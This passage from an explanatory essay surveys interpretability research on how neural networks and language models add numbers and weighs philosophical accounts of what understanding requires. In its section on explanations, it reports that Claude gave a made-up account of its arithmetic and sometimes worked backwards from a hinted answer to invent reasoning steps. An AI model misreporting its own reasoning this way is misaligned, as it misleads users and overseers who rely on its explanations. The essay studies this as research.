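| Keep only the ten directions in that layer | Falls by 50% |
| Remove the ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly (4.73) |
| Keep only the five circles' part of the final scores | Falls by 70% |

The original error was below one in a million, so the improvements hardly matter. It matters more that the network still worked when only the proposed procedure remained, and failed without it. The formulas also explained 95% of the variation in the final scores. This comes close to causal completeness, which requires the proposed variables to determine the entire output.

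### Two procedures with the same accuracy

Other networks compute the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other combined information from different tokens in fixed proportions that it could not adjust to the input. Both learned to add perfectly and represented the numbers as points on circles.

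The ordinary transformer multiplied cosines and sines, a procedure the team calls the Clock. The other network used the Pizza, their name for a procedure that takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Modulo 7, for example, the pairs 1 + 1, 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all make 2, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the line the midpoint is on determines the answer. The network can identify that line using absolute values, which are easier for its layers to compute than products.

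The Pizza works less well when the midpoint of a pair is near the centre, where the lines for different answers are very close together. The midpoints of those four pairs are 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 from the centre. The Pizza's scores shrink in proportion to this distance, so the right answer wins by the smallest margin for 3 + 6. The Clock, by contrast, gives the right answer the same score for all four pairs. A network that uses the Pizza can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

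This difference let Zhong and colleagues tell the procedures apart. They restricted the second network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. A formula can therefore explain most of the variation in a network's scores and still describe the wrong procedure.

Networks can also learn procedures other than these two. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks the team trained had clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves and still added perfectly. The team left explaining those networks to later work.

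*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7 is 23. In one of the Pizza networks, a group of units responded to numbers about four apart, which narrows down the answer much as a remainder does. Several groups with different spacings together single it out. This is compatible with the finding that the networks compute different intermediate values, because whether they use "the same procedure" depends on how much detail the description includes.

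Trigonometric addition also appears in a model that works with images rather than symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image generator that received pictures of two numbers and had to produce a picture of their sum. In a simplified version with only one picture for each number, the generator's activations also followed the trigonometric identities.

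### Many small rules in a language model

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) and explain the models' arithmetic as a collection of heuristics. They first swapped activations between problems to find the parts that mattered. When they replaced the activations of all other parts with averages, the parts they had found preserved 96% of the model's preference for the right answer.

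They then looked at individual units in the later layers of the smaller Llama model. About 200 units per layer were enough for the model to do the arithmetic. In the problem 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Another may respond because the first number is even. Each unit adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make that score the highest.

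The team sorted 91% of the important units into such types. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that type applied to, and by less on other problems. Switching off units chosen to match a particular problem lowered accuracy more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these units per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

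This is good evidence that the units matter for the problems they respond to. The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a unit needed only a 60% overlap with a type to belong to it, and the researchers had defined the types themselves. The 96% measures how much of the behaviour the selected parts preserve, not how much the heuristics explain.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a different account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%.

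A helix is a curve that turns as it rises, like a spiral staircase. The models represent a number by its height, which increases steadily, and its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. 36 and 86 end in the same digit, so they are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. The circle that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd numbers from even ones.

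To test whether GPT-J used this helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with one number changed, then inserted activations for the original number and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The real activations raised it by up to 8.34. A fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

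They then followed the computation through the network. Layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the units in the layers that contribute most to this computation were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to these units with values from their formula, the network performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the real values.

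The account fits some cases better than others. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. In GPT-J, a helix did no better than a polynomial when the task was to divide by 5 and drop the remainder. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, so an explanation of how it adds numbers below 100 may not apply to larger ones.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

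Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they may be describing some of the same units. A unit that reads the circle that repeats every two will respond to even numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues would class as a heuristic. One that reads the height of the sum will respond to a range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues consider such repeating patterns only one part of a larger mechanism.

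The disagreement is about how the model combines the two numbers into a sum. It may rotate one helix by the other, a single procedure that covers every pair, or use separate rules, which may be good for some pairs and poor for others. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities at this step but could not isolate the computation. They have good evidence for the helices before and after the step, but they can't rule out that a collection of rules builds the later helices from the earlier ones.

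### An approximate path and a last-digit path

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind this account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate many of the model's internal computations, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features affect one another and the answer. The graph also includes nodes for the imitation's errors, which nobody can interpret.

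Because the graph describes the imitation, the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the team replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although the team also found a shortcut that worked alongside it.

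A similar swap could distinguish the two-path account of addition from the method taught in schools. Suppose a researcher replaces the activations for the last digits of 36 + 59 with those from 1 + 2. If the model estimates the size of the sum separately, the answer should become 93. If it carries a 1 from the last digits to the tens, the swap should also remove the carry and change the answer to 83.

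| Account | Models | Main evidence | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (Nanda and colleagues) | One small network | Formulas explain 95% of the variation in its scores | Little of its behaviour |
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Four language models | 91% of important units fit a type | How the model represents the numbers that the rules respond to |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Three language models | Formulas for key units keep about 75% of performance | How two helices become one |
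| Two paths (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A graph of interacting features | Most of the model's total computation |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't rank the accounts.

### When a model's explanation doesn't match its computation

When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to add. If so, the description accurately explained how people add but had no connection with the computation that produced the answer.

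A model's written reasoning can still be accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of a calculation. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. Their failure to find a calculation is weaker evidence than the step they did find, because their method detects only some of what the model computes.

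When a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps become part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use them to reach its answer. An explanation requested afterwards can't have helped to produce the answer.

### What counts as using the numbers

A procedure can use the governing variables even if it is unfamiliar. The small network adds with cosines, which is not how children learn to add, but it uses the full value of both numbers. This works because each number has its own position on a circle, and turning by an angle has the same effect as adding.

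Finding the sum inside a network proves little, because the sum is also the answer and so would not be emergent as Li and colleagues use the term. Evidence about the earlier steps is more informative. For example, a researcher might find a representation of the last digit and show that editing it changes the last digit of the answer.

A piecemeal procedure is harder to judge. A unit that responds when the first number is even is a heuristic, because it ignores nearly everything else about the problem. But a collection of such units may respond to every difference that affects the answer. Claude's two paths use the last digits of both numbers and their approximate sizes, which together determine the sum if the estimate is accurate enough. The model therefore doesn't necessarily ignore the numbers just because no single part of it handles them completely.

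A model could add perfectly within a limited range without having one general rule for addition. Someone who has learned column addition can add numbers of any length, but a collection of rules for answers between 0 and 200 may not help at all with 4,000 + 7,000. Tests on longer numbers would help to show whether a model has a general rule, provided it receives those numbers as tokens it can handle. Both language-model studies used numbers that fit into a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

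### How complete a trace must be

A partial trace is enough for some claims. The Dallas experiment supports the claim that Claude used the state as an intermediate step, even though other parts of the model remain unexplained. The claim that Claude used *only* that step would need a much fuller trace, and it is false because Claude also used the shortcut.

Predicting success on untested problems is more demanding, because any unexplained part of the network might change the answer. A computer can check all 12,769 sums in addition modulo 113, so nobody needs a trace to know the network's accuracy. A language model can receive far more problems than anyone could check, so a complete trace would be more useful but also much harder to obtain.

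Tracing a model's whole computation was still very hard in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. Even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, while the reasoning of newer models can run to thousands of words. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain may widen as models grow.

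The language models in these arithmetic studies date from 2021 to 2024, so the findings are weak evidence about how current models add. Each of Anthropic's graphs also describes only one prompt. To show that a model generally adds by two paths, a researcher would have to trace many sums, including some the model gets wrong, and check that the same features play the same role in each.

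## Judging understanding as against competence

Two people could agree on every step by which a small network adds modulo 113 and still disagree about whether it understands addition, because they disagree about what understanding requires. More experiments wouldn't resolve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding "a protean concept". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* covers several rival accounts, including the ability to manipulate a representation, knowledge of causes, and well-connected knowledge. Anyone judging whether a system understands has to choose an account first, because each requires different evidence.

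### What each account would have a tester look for

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skilled behaviour by something that doesn't know the reasons for it. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds without knowing why the design works. Dennett thought comprehension builds up by degrees out of many competences. A tester who follows him would assume that a high score doesn't require comprehension, and would look for further abilities, such as noticing a mistake or using torque for a new purpose.

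Alison Hills gave a more specific list of abilities in 2016. On her account, people who understand why something is so can explain it, draw the right conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose three weights on peg 4 outweigh two on peg 5 (12 against 10). A tester could ask a child why the first side went down and what would happen if someone took one weight off it (the other side would go down, 10 against 8). The tester could also ask how to level the original beam by moving only the two weights (to peg 6). The new cases matter most, because a child can memorize a correct explanation.

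A network that can only output "left", "right" or "balance" can't explain anything. A tester can get its answer to a what-if question by entering the changed numbers, but then the tester, not the network, has turned the question into an input. Language models can fail in the opposite way, by giving a good explanation that they can't apply.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, drops the requirement to explain, so that his account can cover machines. A system understands a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

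1. It contains a model of the target that is adequate for the purpose.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. On the beam, these might be a routine for counting weights and a convention that the first output means "left goes down".
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

To define memorising, Freeborn borrows another idea of Dennett's, that a pattern is real if someone can describe it more briefly than by listing the data. In symbols, a rule H captures something about the data D if

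L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest description. A plain table of the 625 balance-beam answers takes about 990 bits. The weight-first rule is wrong on 112 arrangements, and a list of those exceptions takes about 500 bits, so the rule captures part of the pattern. A program that compares torques needs no exceptions. With ten weights and ten pegs, the table would grow to about 15,850 bits, while the program would stay almost the same length. Understanding therefore comes in degrees on this account, with a pure lookup table at the bottom.

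Freeborn also proposes a behavioural check of whether the answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, doubling the number of weights on both sides never changes which side goes down. The addition rule fails this check, because it predicts that one weight on peg 5 will go down against two on peg 3, but that the scale will balance when both numbers double. Freeborn says that passing is necessary but not enough. The weight-first rule passes, and so would a system that always answered "left".

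His fourth condition is harder to apply, because it depends on what counts as part of the system. In one of his experiments, a network with 4,481 parameters used 262,144 points to learn a function that equals zero on the surface of a doughnut shape. A standard program then drew the learned surface, which correctly had one hole. Freeborn concludes that the system understands this property. But the network never outputs a number of holes, and he describes the drawing program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. The system meets his condition that it must work out the property itself only if the program is part of it.

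Freeborn expects most deep learning systems to have real but "fractured" understanding. A flexible network can fit its training data with a patchwork of local rules, training finds such patchworks easily, and once the error is low there is little pressure to replace them. He lists five signs of this:

- The internal variables don't match the natural ones.
- Many local rules do the work of a few general ones.
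- Behaviour changes abruptly where one rule gives way to another.
- Some rules rely on cues that hold only in the training data.
- The network mixes its variables together, so that no part can be reused separately.

The hypothesis explains why a system can do well on hard problems and badly on easy ones, but it is difficult to refute because it only concerns what usually happens. Freeborn's own examples are mostly networks that found a fairly unified model. His evidence for fractures comes mainly from other people's work on shortcuts and arithmetic heuristics. Only a count over many networks would show how common fractures are.

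In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz grade understanding by what a researcher finds inside the system. At the lowest of their three tiers, conceptual understanding, a network has a feature that stands for one thing. The feature should respond to that thing however it appears, respond strongly to little else, and affect the output. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, had such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. On the balance beam, a feature for a torque of 6 should respond to two weights on peg 3 and to three on peg 2, but not to four on peg 1.

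The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, requires the network to connect features into facts and sometimes to update those facts, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the third tier, principled understanding, one procedure replaces many stored facts, as when the small network learned to add by rotating around circles.

Beckmann and Queloz warn that language models run many mechanisms of mixed quality side by side. In one case, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the content overrode it. A tester who finds a good mechanism therefore also has to check how often it determines the answer.

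Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems. This would explain why people and machines fail on different items. But a defender could also use the idea to excuse any failure by saying that the system has its own kind of understanding. Testers can prevent this by specifying in advance what each kind should enable a system to do.

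### The same facts, different verdicts

Suppose a network compares torques on most beams but picks the heavier side when the torques are close. Freeborn could say that it understands the beam to a degree and over a certain range. Beckmann and Queloz could say that it has the model but would not trust it as they would a person with the same score, because it may switch to a simpler mechanism without warning. On Hills's account, whether the network understands depends on which beams count as similar cases. The accounts do not differ about what the network does, so a tester can avoid the dispute by stating when it compares torques and when it doesn't.

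They divide differently over a procedure that is unfamiliar but reliable. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network that adds with circles meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, including Hills's, because it gets new sums right. That reading of Hills is generous, since the network can't explain a sum to anyone. Freeborn holds that unfamiliar internal variables make a system's understanding less like a scientist's but don't rule out understanding. His position seems better here because the procedure works on every pair of numbers.

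Freeborn also accepts models that a system can't report. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, but her brain must have captured some regularities in how balls move. A colony of honeybees can in effect average the directions and distances that several returning foragers signal by dancing, although no single bee can do the trigonometry. Hills's account would not count either case as understanding why. No crow or ape could meet its standard, however well it did on a trap test, so people who test animals need an account that some animals could satisfy and others fail.

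### Whether the model is about anything

Some sceptics would reject all of this evidence. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside the text. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk but can't help when the other person has an emergency, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

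This prediction about behaviour has held up poorly, since language models now give useful advice about many situations they have never encountered. But the argument would still apply if the octopus succeeded. Suppose a network is tested on which way a balance beam will tip. It receives the numbers 3, 4, 2 and 5 and correctly answers "left", because 3 × 4 is more than 2 × 5. The same answer would be correct if the numbers were the sides of two rectangles and the question were which has the larger area. Nothing in the network's inputs or outputs distinguishes torque from area, so even a perfect score and a complete trace would not show that it understands balance beams in particular.

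Freeborn replies that the system includes its bridge principles. If a camera counts the weights and pegs and passes the numbers to the network, the internal value rises and falls with the torque on a real beam. Freeborn requires these routines to be fixed in advance and to run automatically, because otherwise the user would supply the interpretation. This is a good answer for a system with a camera, but the sceptic seems to be right about the network alone, and the safer claim is that the network compares two products.

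Beckmann and Queloz mention a second reply, that an internal state can acquire the function of representing something through training. If the developers trained the network on records of real beams, its errors were errors about beams. That gives us a reason to say the state represents torque, but it doesn't enable the network to tell torque from area. Someone who thinks understanding requires that ability won't find the reply convincing.

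Freeborn separates the question of whether a language model understands language from the question of whether that gives it an understanding of the world. Evidence about grammar doesn't settle the second question. Many current models also learn from images, so an argument about training on text alone doesn't apply to them directly, though it is still unclear how much images add.

### What each kind of evidence permits

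The most common mistake is to make a claim that needs a later step in the investigation than the tester has reached. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this for probes by imagining someone throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. With the right equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word. The table assumes that the tester has also run the controls for each method.

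| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits | Commonest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The system answers items of this kind correctly at this rate | It has the ability that the test is named after |
| Error pattern | Its answers fit this rule better than the listed rivals | It carries out this rule internally |
| Transfer | Its success doesn't depend on the features that changed | It has the general concept |
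| Consistency | Its answers fit one model of the environment in the cases tested | The model is correct, or the system stores it |
| Few-example learning | It extends examples according to this variable more than a comparison system does | It used the variable in its original task |
| Probe | The variable is decodable from this layer | The network knows or uses the variable |
| Intervention | The output depends on the variable under the conditions tested | The variable accounts for everything the network does |
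| Full trace | This procedure produces the answers on the inputs covered | The procedure will work on any input |

A benchmark score is enough to show that a model performs well, as long as the tester specifies what the model was tested on, but showing that the model represents and uses the variables that govern the task requires at least a probe and an intervention.

### A verdict on a network that scores 97%

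Suppose a developer reports that a network scores 97% on balance-beam problems and concludes that it "understands balance beams". The network receives four numbers, the weight count and peg position on each side, and outputs "left", "right" or "balance". It was trained on 225 of the 625 possible arrangements and tested on the other 400.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 388 of 400 right | 392 for the addition rule with a tie-break |
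| Error pattern | All 12 errors occur where the lighter side wins by a torque of one | About 72 errors for the weight-first rule |
| Transfer: one side on pegs 6 to 8 | 585 of 750 right (78%) | 620 (83%) for always picking the side with the greater distance |
| Consistency: sets of three sides that its answers rank without contradiction | 2,283 of 2,300 | 2,300 for the addition rule |
| Few-example learning: score for respecting torque | 0.80 | 0.30 for an untrained copy |
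| Probe: R² for both torques | 0.995 | 0.90 from the inputs, 0.92 from an untrained copy |
| Intervention: answers that match the edited torques | 441 of 450, but 22 of 50 when the edited torques differ by one | 40 of 500 for random edits of the same size |
| Trace | One path carries the number of weights straight to the output, and removing it cuts the errors from 12 to 2 | No account of how the network computes torque |

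The score doesn't show that the network multiplies, because a rule that adds weight and distance, with a suitable tie-break, would score slightly higher. The network's errors show that it wasn't using this rule. It got six of the eight test arrangements that the rule gets wrong right, and ten of its 12 errors were on arrangements that the rule gets right. The network is also unlikely to have memorised answers, because it got eight of its own training arrangements wrong, all in the same way as the others it got wrong.

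The consistency result adds little, since the addition rule does better on it. The probe and the intervention matter most, because together they show that the torques are decodable and that the answer usually depends on them. The trace explains the exception. The path that carries the number of weights pushes the answer towards the heavier side, which can change the answer when the torques are nearly equal.

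Nobody knows how the network obtains the torques. Each side has only 25 combinations of weight and peg, so the network could have stored 25 products without learning to multiply. A stored list would have no entry for peg 6, which fits the poor transfer result. But a network that had learned to multiply only over a narrow range might fail in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether the network memorized the products or learned to multiply.

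A fair verdict would be:

With one to five weights on pegs 1 to 5, the network represents the torque on each side and normally uses both torques to choose its answer. When the torques differ by only one, it tends to favour the side with more weight. The evidence doesn't show that the network multiplies weight by distance, and it gives no reason to rely on the network beyond peg 5.

On Freeborn's account, the developer could add that the network partially understands this range of beams, provided that the system includes whatever counts the weights. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, the network has a model of the current state but hasn't been shown to have the principle. On Hills's account, it doesn't understand why beams tip, because it can't explain any of its answers. The unqualified claim that the network "understands balance beams" is too strong on all three accounts, and it would mislead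 a customer whose beam has a sixth peg. The developer could test for a stronger verdict by training a new copy on beams with up to ten pegs, leaving out peg 7, and then testing it on that peg. A network that had learned to multiply should get those beams right, while a stored list of products would have no entries for them.
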